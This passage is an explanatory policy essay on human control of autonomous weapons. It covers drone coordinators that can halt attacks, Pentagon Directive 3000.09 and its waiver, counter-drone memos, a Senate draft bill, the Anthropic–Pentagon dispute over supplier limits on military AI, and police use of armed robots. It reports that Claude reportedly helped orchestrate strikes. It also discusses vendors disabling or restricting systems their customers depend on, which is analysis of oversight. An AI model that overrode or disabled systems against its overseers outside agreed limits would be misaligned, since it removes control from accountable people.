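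When orders conflict, a stop from any authorised person should come first. A machine's stop should come next and override all earlier orders to attack, whoever gave them. Suppose an operator orders an attack at 10:00 and the coordinating machine orders a hold at 10:04. If people always ranked above machines, the drones would continue to the target, even though the operator gave the order without knowing what the coordinator detected four minutes later. A person who has seen the reason for a machine's stop can reverse it, unless another authorised person has also ordered a stop, in which case the attack waits until somebody senior to both people decides. A machine's orders to reposition come last.

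Investigators need to be able to tell these orders apart afterwards. The log should record who or what gave each order, when it arrived, what the sensors showed and which orders the units rejected. It should also include the occasions when the coordinator detected something and did not stop, since those may be when people were killed.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical design that could support much of this. A coordinating system would give each drone a digital credential, and authority could only get narrower at each step down from the commander. Withdrawing one credential would withdraw authority from every machine beneath it. For chosen types of attack, several officers' systems would each have to authorize the attack before a weapon could fire. This resembles the asymmetric rule, because those attacks would need several approvals but one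 order would be enough to stop them.

The design remains a proposal. Blycha and colleagues list testing among their open questions and leave the application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. The single withdrawal order would need the same authentication as any other stop order, and it can't reach a drone that has lost contact. Until the link returns, the search-and-rescue drone in their mountain example depends on limits that people loaded before launch.

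### Twelve drones and a bus

In an invented case, a coordinator directs twelve attack drones against two missile launchers. An officer has approved eight drones for the first launcher, which stands beside a road, and four for the second, two kilometres away. Twenty seconds before the eight drones are due to strike, a bus enters the target area around the first launcher. Sending a picture to the operator and getting an order back takes eight seconds, not counting the operator's time to think.

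Assume the drones fly at 30 metres per second and need four seconds to turn away safely. The coordinator takes one second to recognise the bus and another to get an order to the drones.

| Seconds after the bus enters | If only the operator can stop the attack | If the coordinator can stop it too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drones continue | The coordinator recognises the bus |
| 2 | The drones continue | The eight drones turn away, 540 metres from the launcher |
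| 4 | The operator receives the first picture of the bus | The operator receives the same picture |
| 6 | The operator is still deciding | The operator learns that the drones have turned away |
| 12 | Last moment to send a stop order | The operator can keep looking |
| 16 | Last moment for the order to arrive | The drones are circling |
| 20 | The drones strike if no order has arrived | Nothing strikes the first launcher |

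Without the coordinator, the operator has eight seconds to notice the bus, understand what it means and give the order. An operator looking at the right screen could do that, but one watching twelve drones might be looking at a different screen, and supervisors of large groups are sometimes overloaded for minutes at a time. If the link took 16 seconds instead of eight, the operator would have no time.

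The coordinator turns the drones away first, and the operator decides afterwards whether to resume the attack. At 10 metres per second, the bus needs 20 seconds to cross an area 200 metres wide. If the operator studies the picture for 20 seconds after learning of the stop and then authorises the attack again, the order reaches the drones 30 seconds after the bus entered the area. They strike 18 seconds later, about half a minute behind schedule.

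The information behind that second approval also goes out of date. The operator's latest picture is four seconds old when it arrives, the order takes another four seconds to reach the drones, and the final approach takes 18 seconds. A second bus could appear during those 26 seconds, so the coordinator has to keep its authority to stop the attack after a person has restarted it.

The four drones heading for the second launcher can continue if nothing has changed there and the officer's reasons for attacking it did not depend on destroying the first. The coordinator must suspend both the drones assigned to the first launcher and the task itself, or the other four drones might take over the task.

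The coordinator can suggest sending the eight circling drones to the second launcher instead, and have them ready, but the officer has to approve the change. Efficient software might skip this step because the officer has already approved that target, but the approval was for an attack by four drones. Twelve would triple the explosive power and could kill people in buildings that four would not have damaged.

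A half-minute delay may let the launcher drive off or fire. If the officer knows before take-off that the launcher is about to fire at a crowded town, turning the drones away could lead to more deaths than there are people on the bus. The officer may then decide that the coordinator should warn the operator without stopping the drones. This would leave the operator eight seconds to respond, and the officer would be accountable for the decision.

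## How much human judgement does United States policy require, and who can waive the checks?

An officer who tells a coordinating machine to warn the operator but not to stop the attack is working within rules set years earlier, mainly in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it in 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the current version in January 2023, when she held the same post. The directive sets conditions for designing, testing, approving and using autonomous weapons. It doesn't prohibit lethal ones, although the Congressional Research Service notes that many news reports have said it does. The Deputy Secretary can waive one of the conditions, a review by senior officials, when the need is urgent.

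The directive covers armed systems, whether or not the force they use is lethal. It excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles. Like the Geneva draft, it does not make clear whether its rules apply to a computer that carries no weapon but assigns targets to armed drones.

### How much judgement is "appropriate"?

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no numerical standard for this, such as a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of drones per operator. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of a single weapon. On this view, a sailor may switch on an anti-missile gun without approving each shot, while a pilot attacking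 a lorry in a town might have to approve that specific attack.

Flexibility is sensible for a policy that covers everything from missiles to armed robots, but it makes it hard to show that any particular weapon fails the test. If a reviewer thinks one person is enough to command a hundred armed drones, nothing in the text can prove the reviewer wrong.

The rules about what operators see and know are more concrete. The display must clearly show which actions the person performs and which the system performs, report the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify operators' training, and commanders must use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval. In 2003, an automatic mode led a Patriot battery to shoot down an American F-18. A display that met these rules would have made that mode hard to overlook.

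### How much testing is enough?

The U.S. Department of Defense requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic trials against an enemy who adapts. Testers must look for behaviour that the designers did not expect, and the services must test again when they change the software. These duties apply however the department buys the weapon, including through a fast-track purchase.

The goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The department adds that this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. That is fair, but the directive doesn't say what level is acceptable, so nobody can use it to check whether a weapon meets the goal.

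A numerical limit on a weapon's error rate would also show how much testing it needs. If the weapon makes no mistakes in 30 independent trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about one in ten. They would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. Simulations can supply many of those trials, but only if the simulated battlefield resembles the real one. A service that wants a weapon next month will often have time to run 30 trials but not 3,000.

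### Two rounds of senior review

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before full development begins and again before anyone fields them. The under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

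In the first round, the officials verify that the design leaves room for human judgement, limits the time and area of each attack, and accounts for the risk to people and objects that aren't targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

By the second round, the services must have demonstrated that training and displays let operators exercise judgement, and lawyers must have completed their review. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour after it enters service.

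An approval covers only the weapon and the job that the officials considered. If the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, it must go through the whole review again. Approval to hunt for missile launchers in an empty desert should therefore not carry over to a city.

### Weapons that skip the review

The department exempts four groups of weapons from this review. The examples below are invented, but the reasons come from the directive.

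| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that attacks only the ship its operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised gun that shoots down drones swarming a staffed base | No | It defends people locally against objects |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship on operations | No | It defends a deployed vehicle against objects |
| A device that selects drones and disables them with radio energy | No | Its force is neither lethal nor physical, and its targets are objects |
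| A gun that selects and fires at people crossing a fence | Yes | Its targets are people |
| A drone that searches a valley and attacks any launcher it finds | Yes | It selects its own targets and isn't defending anything nearby |

The exemptions for defensive guns apply only to "materiel" targets, the military's word for equipment. A crewed speedboat is arguably materiel, so a supervised gun that fires on it automatically might be exempt and still kill the crew. The directive leaves the definition to a Pentagon dictionary and doesn't address this case.

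Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and room for human judgement. The department also has to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. A navy crew therefore can't, on its own, turn a missile-defence gun into one that searches a coastline for targets, even if the software would allow it.

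### What an urgent waiver lifts

Any of the four officials who share the two reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver can remove the requirements for senior approval and for what officials must verify before giving it.

The waiver doesn't cover the other parts of the directive, which require human judgement and testing, oblige the services to obtain a legal review, and require anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons to comply with the law of war. No Pentagon official could waive that law in any case, because it binds the United States whatever the department's policy is. A waiver therefore doesn't change the legal problem facing a commander who launches a weapon that can't tell a bus from a missile launcher.

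However, the waiver removes a real protection. The service must still test the weapon and train its crews, but three senior officials no longer confirm that it has done so, which leaves the people in the greatest hurry to field the weapon checking their own work.

The waiver is also easier to get than the approval it replaces. An ordinary review needs three officials to agree, so any of them can block a weapon, whereas a waiver needs only one official to request it and the Deputy Secretary to sign it. If the Vice Chairman refused to approve a weapon, nothing in the text would stop the policy chief from asking the Deputy Secretary to waive the review. The text doesn't define "urgent", make waivers expire or require officials to carry out the missed review later.

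### What Congress finds out

The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It must be unclassified, but the Secretary may add a classified annex. The requirement also covers any directive that replaces the current one.

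During a war, a military service could field a weapon, use it and lose it within thirty days, before legislators heard about it. The notice gives them grounds to ask questions, cut a budget or change the law, but they can't use it to stop the first attack.

Earlier laws also require the department to tell the committees within 30 days of changing the directive and, until the end of 2029, to report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress has now added legal reviews to that annual report. The notice of changes matters because the department could avoid waivers by changing the directive to exempt a whole class of weapons. Legislators would then get one explanation for the class instead of one for each weapon.

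These reports go to committees, not to the public, so outsiders have trouble counting the reviews and waivers. The Congressional Research Service wrote in January 2025 that the United States was not known to have lethal autonomous weapons in its inventory, using a definition that excludes supervised defensive guns. This suggests that senior officials had approved few or no such weapons for fielding. But that account wouldn't include secret weapons, and it doesn't show how many weapons officials had approved for development or what has happened since.

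### New targeting rules and a late revision

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how its staffs choose targets, but did not announce it. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, which describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It also describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and contains a warning that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

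The same document cautions that commanders remain responsible for what happens in their area and that the military must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide any. Doctrine guides how staffs work and doesn't repeal the directive, so a weapon that initiates its own attacks would still have to go through the reviews.

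When Bloomberg News asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Another official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that a human operator has always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09. That misstates the directive, whose drafters deliberately left out the phrase "in the loop". The claim may describe what crews do today, but only if a sailor who switches a gun to automatic counts as in the loop for every shot that follows.

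A person in the loop may also rely on bad information. Early in the war against Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that its records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data was out of date. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. Neither Bloomberg News nor NOTUS reports that AI chose the school, but human approval adds little if the person relies on the same wrong label as the software. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg News that software could help, for example by comparing targets with public maps and flagging mismatches for a person to examine.

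On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. He complained of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents and ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. There was no sign of a published revision by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

The instructions for the revision leave the Pentagon a lot of room. The new version must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and fit the memorandum's general policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person who watches the results of one attack and adjusts the next could meet that definition. The order for the update doesn't mention human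 judgement, or require the Pentagon to drop the phrase. Part of the policy will be secret, because Trump ordered a classified annex.

In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of claiming to support constitutional rights without acting to protect them. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill people and so easier to go to war. Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite, is less worried because he trusts the military to insist on weapons that work.

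Horowitz has a point, since no commander wants a weapon that hits friendly forces. But reliability is different from human judgement. A weapon could be very reliable at hitting missile launchers and still attack one as a school bus passes.

### When delay counts as a risk

On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of equipment that brings down drones over American bases and other sites. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials who handle requests must treat delay as an operational risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which runs the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days,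 the applicant must tell the Secretary's office.

The memo also shortens the checks. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review that another service has done for the same equipment and use, unless something important has changed. When tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues.

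Hegseth reissued the memo on 5 November with small corrections. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must now record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The new copy also drops a sentence giving one of the department's deputy general counsels a role in coordinating fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews still go to the department's top lawyers, but through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon gave Vincent no immediate explanation, and the change may be purely clerical.

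None of this waives Directive 3000.09. The department's announcement, as printed in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the memo leaves the rules on operational use alone and authorises no breach of the law. ("Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

However, counter-drone weapons are the least likely to face the senior review. Most would be semi-autonomous or would qualify for a defensive exemption, because a drone counts as an object and a swarm counts as a saturation attack. The main remaining checks on these weapons are testing, safety reviews and legal reviews, which Hegseth wants done faster.

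There are good reasons to hurry. Unauthorised drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and one military service gains little by repeating a safety test that another did properly. The memo tells commanders to weigh both the risk of delay and the risk of using the equipment. But an official with doubts now has to justify a refusal in writing to a task force that has promised to remove barriers, which is a strong incentive to say yes. Almost everything that flies near a base inside the United States is also harmless, and the Patriot's automatic mode went wrong in 2003 under that same condition.

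### A command for autonomous warfare

Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. On 30 November, the project's leaders set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October for having the headquarters working at a basic level (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

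Creating a new command of this kind requires a law. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't pass one, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". In early December the head of the House Armed Services Committee signalled doubts about the plan, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The command's place in the checks matters for human control. The Pentagon wants it to buy weapons much as the Army or Navy does, and also to have a role in fighting with them. One headquarters would then develop drones, press for their approval and suffer the consequences if approval came late. Under the present directive, its commander could neither approve an autonomous weapon nor ask for a waiver, because only the four senior officials can request one. A revised directive could change that, so one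 of the first things to check in it is who may request or sign a waiver.

### What the Senate committee wants in law

The Pentagon can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can rewrite a law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 that would put much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the text. It isn't hostile to these weapons, and the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the draft would require several safeguards:

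- human operators can supervise the system
- they have a way to intervene or end its operation
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- the people controlling it get enough data to monitor it
- the system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The draft also includes the directive's review process, criteria for testing, and a repository for reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository may be the most useful part, because its record of near misses would begin to show how often supervision works.

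The fallback to manual control is harder to interpret. A drone that has lost its radio link can't return to manual control, so a strict reading would rule out the weapons the military wants for fighting under jamming, while a loose reading would accept a switch that works only before launch. NOTUS also found that the draft doesn't spell out what human judgement would look like. The list of safeguards makes the phrase more specific than it is now, but an operator could have every safeguard on the list and still have only six seconds to use them.

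The committee gives much of the work of checking compliance to the Pentagon's office for operational testing, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The draft is stricter on nuclear weapons and would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties proposed such a ban in 2023, and the United States already promises, as a matter of policy, to keep a human in the loop. The draft would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to prohibit in a separate bill. It is also unclear whether the ban would cover a system like the Soviet Perimeter, in which officers would have made the decision but relied almost entirely on its sensors.

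None of this was law by early December. On 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expected lawmakers to settle the bill together with defence spending, on which they were far apart. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the bill, the next one will need a new bill. The safeguards might well survive, because they closely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

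### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI to the military can also try to limit its use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations against Iran. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war. According to Bloomberg News, the company and the Pentagon fell out because Anthropic insisted that humans should make the final decision to use force and that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons".

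Part of Anthropic's case is about engineering. If a company warned that its missile fuses failed in the cold, few people would accuse it of trying to control military decisions. A supplier may know its product's weaknesses better than the buyer, and Pentagon policy calls for weapons that work reliably under realistic conditions. Anthropic's objection also includes the word "yet", so better test results could answer it.

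The Pentagon's case is about who decides how the software is used. The official who spoke to NOTUS put responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software". Voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but neither can hold a company's executives to account for how a war goes. A supplier might also change its limits under new management, or apply them in a situation it didn't foresee.

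In June the White House sided with the Pentagon in this argument, without naming Anthropic. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

The rule makes good sense for a remote off switch at a company's headquarters, because an enemy who broke into the company could use the switch during a battle. Even someone who agrees with Anthropic about autonomous weapons should worry about that. A limit that both sides write into the contract is different, because commanders know about it before they plan. NSPM-11 leaves it unclear whether the government may still accept such a limit, or a model that its makers have trained to refuse certain orders.

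The Pentagon and Anthropic may be closer on present practice than their dispute suggests. The Pentagon maintains that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself, and Anthropic wants humans to make the final decision. They disagree about whether a supplier may insist on this, and about what happens when the Pentagon changes its mind. A contract is a weak way to settle this, because another supplier might not ask for the limit. Horowitz suggested to NOTUS that Congress could put into law the central role of humans in decisions about force. Such a law would bind every supplier and every future defence secretary until Congress changed it.

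### Is the waiver a loophole?

Suppose an enemy missile launcher that appears for only a few minutes at a time is killing soldiers every night. A military service has tested a drone that can find such launchers without a radio link, but senior officials need four months to review it. Defenders of the waiver can fairly question what the review would add if the tests are sound. They can also point out that a lawful shortcut is better than an unofficial one, because without a waiver, officials might call the drone semi-autonomous and field it anyway, with no notice to Congress.

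Critics can answer that almost any need looks urgent in a war. Nothing in the text stops a Deputy Secretary from signing a waiver in the first week of a conflict and leaving it in force for years. Congress would learn of the waiver only afterwards, perhaps partly through a classified annex.

The exemptions strengthen the critics' argument. A crew with six seconds to stop a missile doesn't need a waiver, because supervised defensive guns are exempt from the review. The weapons that require review are mostly those that search for targets or fire on people. The attacker usually chooses when to use these, so an emergency is a weaker excuse for skipping their review.

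That is a reason to narrow the waiver, not to abolish it. The Deputy Secretary could limit each waiver to a named weapon, a place and a period of perhaps 90 days, and have someone outside the service confirm the test results before the first use. The senior review would go ahead while the weapon was in the field, and the waiver would lapse if the officials refused approval. A waiver for a weapon that chooses its own targets doesn't currently have to end, but the White House has already accepted expiry dates for another kind of exception. Under NSPM-11, an agency that wants to keep working with a banned AI supplier can get an exception for at most a year.

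## How have police used armed robots in emergencies, and who had to approve?

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon. American police departments write their own rules on force, within limits that courts, legislatures and local councils set. In 2016, the Dallas police department's general orders let officers use any available weapon once they were entitled to use deadly force, so nobody had to change a rule before arming a bomb-disposal robot with explosives.

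### How Dallas police built a robot bomb

Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, began shooting at police just before 9 p.m. on 7 July, as a protest march was ending. He killed five officers and wounded nine others and two civilians, according to Police1's *Timeline*. Officers followed a trail of blood through a community college, and by about 10 p.m. the department's tactical unit, SWAT, had confined him to an alcove on the second floor. A negotiator talked to him for roughly four hours. Johnson refused to surrender and falsely claimed to have planted bombs around the city centre. He and the police exchanged more than 200 rounds during the standoff.

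Police chief David Brown told SWAT to find a creative way to stop Johnson without putting another officer in the line of fire. He later said they improvised the plan in 15 or 20 minutes, according to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016).

*Standoff* (Thompson, 2020), a history of the attack, describes the alternatives that SWAT considered. Tear gas might have driven Johnson out shooting, and many officers had no gas masks with them. The unit's heaviest rifles could fire through the wall, but officers didn't know exactly where he was and hadn't finished searching the building, where two students were hiding, as DW reported. One of the unit's robots could hold a shotgun, but it moved so slowly that Johnson could probably have disabled it first, whereas an explosive only had to get close to him.

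Jeremy Borchardt, the officer who proposed the bomb, wanted to use about a pound (450 grams) of explosive. His sergeant, Josh Hertel, refused at first. The unit normally used a few grams to open a door, and nobody knew how much the corridor would concentrate the blast. Hertel also pointed out that they had Johnson contained, and that he might escape and kill more people if they pulled back to a safe distance and the bomb failed. Borchardt eventually persuaded Hertel, who told the team to start building the bomb and to call an explosives expert for advice.

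Brown, the most senior person involved, gave the final approval. He asked how much explosive the police were using, told them not to bring the building down, and said this "was the extent of my guidance". Borchardt drove the robot down the hallway by remote control, and it did nothing by itself. At about 1:28 a.m. the police detonated the charge, killing Johnson. Though Brown approved the attack, in these accounts a sergeant who knew about explosives and was standing near the corridor asked the hardest questions.

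In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The prosecutor noted that a grand jury must examine every police shooting, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The decision meant that nobody would stand trial, but it didn't establish that the plan was wise. The authorities withheld the ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, KERA News (2018) reported, so outsiders can't check what Johnson was saying before the police decided to kill him.

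### Could the police have waited?

SWAT officers contained Johnson for about three and a half hours before the explosion. Marjorie Cohn, a law professor quoted in the Dallas Observer's *In Defense of That Killer Robot*, argued that if nobody was in immediate danger, the police could have waited him out, arrested him and put him on trial.

According to Time, Brown had come to believe that Johnson might charge at any moment and kill many more officers before they could stop him. The police considered waiting but judged it too dangerous. The officers guarding the corridor were behind chest-high panels and concrete-block walls, a short distance from a man who had already fired at them. They couldn't leave, because Johnson might then have escaped.

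The Dallas Observer's article relies more on the bomb threat, since Johnson could have blown up any officer who came close enough to arrest him. The threat explains why nobody walked down the hallway, but it is a weaker reason for using explosives. If he had really had a bomb beside him, the police charge might have set it off. Killing him also would not have disarmed a bomb on a timer elsewhere in the city.

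Using a robot also complicates the usual self-defence justification for deadly force. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, asked what it means for police to use deadly force to protect themselves when they may be far away. In Dallas, the officers were still close enough for Johnson to shoot them. If a robot could have guarded the corridor alone, the danger to the officers would have been a much weaker reason to kill him.

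Wanebo (2018), in *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, examines how American constitutional law deals with this. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that police may not kill a suspect merely to prevent an escape. *Graham v. Connor* (1989) asks whether the force was reasonable, and gives officers some leeway because they often have to decide in a split second. Wanebo argues that officers who send a robot almost always have time to think, so courts should give them less leeway. He would add four questions:

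- How much time did the officers have to decide?
- Were there practical non-lethal alternatives, and did the officers consider them?
- Was the situation stable or changing?
- Was the suspect an imminent threat, or only in a position to become one?

The second question would cover a robot carrying a flashbang, which stuns people with light and noise and which CNN describes as a normal load for police robots. The fourth question is the hardest to answer for Dallas. A man with a rifle in an alcove can always start shooting again, but if police treated every armed man in a hiding place as an imminent threat, they would never have to wait.

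Wanebo, then a law student, concludes that the Dallas police were reckless but acted reasonably and constitutionally. That seems right on the public evidence, mainly because Johnson had already killed five people and kept shooting. But whether the police should have waited depends partly on whether the negotiations were making progress, and the transcripts would be the best evidence of that.

### San Francisco's one-week rule

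A 2021 California law, Assembly Bill 481 (AB 481), requires police to get public approval for equipment it classes as military, including all remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones, armed or not. When San Francisco drew up its policy under the law, it had to decide what its robots could do.

Aaron Peskin, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, initially proposed a ban on using robots to apply force against any person. The police objected, according to Har and Lauer (2022) in *Police can now legally use killer robots*. The department had no plans to put guns on robots but wanted to be able to attach explosives to them, to break through barricades or disorient a suspect. According to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Police Can Now Use Robots for Potentially Deadly Force* (2022), the department acknowledged that such a charge could injure or kill someone.

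On 29 November 2022 the board voted 8–3 for a version that permitted robots to use deadly force only if three conditions were met. Members of the public or officers had to be at imminent risk of death. Officers had to have tried other kinds of force or de-escalation, or have concluded that these would not work. One of a few high-ranking officers also had to authorise the attack.

The second condition was weaker than it looks, because officers could meet it without trying anything else. A team that had discussed its other options and rejected them, as the Dallas team did, would have met it. The third condition gave the decision to a senior officer instead of the people at the scene, but this would have helped only if that officer questioned the plan rather than just approving it.

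On 6 December, after protests outside City Hall, the supervisors unanimously reversed the decision. Some of them thought the public had not had enough time to discuss it (Crowe, 2022, *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force*). They called the ban temporary and sent the question back to a committee. A week later, the board passed the equipment ordinance.

The San Francisco Police Department's posted *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* still says that "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option". It makes no exception for emergencies, so even the chief can't authorise a robot to use deadly force. Only trained operators may steer the robots, and they must log each use and report it to an assistant chief or a delegate. On 30 June 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 to let the police keep using their equipment as described in the latest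 annual report (*Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

That report, San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026), shows that most robot work is ordinary. Officers used small throwable robots with cameras seven times in 2025, during searches and high-risk operations, and nobody was hurt. They used the other robots only in training. The department reports owning no weaponised vehicles or aircraft.

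The ban covers deadly force but not every use of explosives near people. The policy lets officers use explosive breaching tools when a suspect has barricaded himself in, but it doesn't specify whether a robot may carry the charge to the door. An officer could argue that a charge meant for a door is not a "deadly force option".

In two standoffs in Maine, police used robots to set off explosives that were not meant to kill anyone, but each explosion was followed by a shooting. In 2018, police in the town of Dixmont used a robot to place a small charge that was supposed to knock down an outside wall, but it collapsed the roof. Police then shot the man inside twice. He survived, and the state settled his lawsuit over the explosives. In 2020, police blew a door off a house and shot the suspect dead when he came out firing.

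### Oakland and the reach of AB 481

The Oakland police considered arming robots with shotguns. Har and Lauer reported in 2022 that the police dropped the idea after a public backlash but still planned to fit the robots with pepper spray. Adding a gun takes little engineering. The maker of the Dallas robot already sold a mount for a modified shotgun that police can also use to break through doors.

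AB 481 requires a police force to get approval from its local governing body, such as a city council, before it seeks money for military equipment, buys it or uses it. The law doesn't forbid armed robots. The police must also publish an annual report on the equipment's use, cost, complaints and any breaches of policy, then hold a public meeting. If the governing body finds that the police have not met the law's standards, it can refuse to renew the policy or require changes to it.

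Approval also covers the purpose and manner of use. The natural reading is that a Californian force that owned a bomb-disposal robot could not improvise a robot bomb, as Dallas police did, unless its policy already allowed that. John Lindsay-Poland, who was monitoring the law for the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, told Har and Lauer that many approved policies were vague about armed robots, so some departments might assume they had permission.

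The law regulates equipment long before an emergency but doesn't name the officer who must approve an attack during one, so each local policy has to. For example, San Francisco's policy requires at least a team leader in the tactical unit to approve a flashbang, while the abandoned robot rule allowed only much more senior officers to approve an attack.

Compliance has also been uneven. San Francisco police acquired six drones in May 2024 without following the required process, according to a complaint published by the AFSC, *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* (Tu, 2024). The same year, Supervisor Dean Preston said the police had failed to provide the annual report (48 Hills, *SF cops haven’t disclosed the latest in military gear*, 2024). The board later approved a separate drone policy, and the department's 2025 report lists 98 drones.

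Police departments also differ in which weapon deployments they report. Long Beach reports how often officers take out their rifles and launchers, as well as how often they fire them, according to AFSC's *AB 481 Requirements and Implementation* (2025), while some other departments leave out deployments without a shot. If police drove an armed robot up to a man and he surrendered without a shot being fired, one city might report the incident and another might not, although threatening someone with a weapon is a serious use of power.

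### Drones that confront school shooters

The newest machines of this kind are small drones that Campus Guardian Angel, a private company in Austin, Texas, keeps in locked boxes inside schools. If a teacher presses an alarm, pilots in Austin fly the drones towards the attacker. The first installation is at Deltona High School in Florida, about 1,600 km from the pilots (Roebuck, 2026, *Could drones stop a school shooter?*). The school planned to have 39 drones for its 1,700 students (Blad, 2026, *Drones to Stop School Shootings*).

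The drones can sound sirens, flash strobe lights, spray pepper gel and ram people. Bill King, a company executive, says artificial intelligence does not operate them. Pilots steer using live video and maps of the building made beforehand. According to Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026), if a child is walking down a corridor with a gun, operators try to talk the child into putting it down. If someone is already shooting, they go straight to pepper gel or ramming.

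These weapons are less lethal than a bomb, but a hit to the head could badly injure a child. Hartman (2026), in *Photos*, reports that the drones weigh about two pounds (0.9 kg), can fly indoors at up to 50 miles an hour, and can knock a punching dummy to the ground. At 50 miles an hour, a drone carries about 225 joules of energy, nearly twice as much as a baseball pitched at 90 miles an hour.

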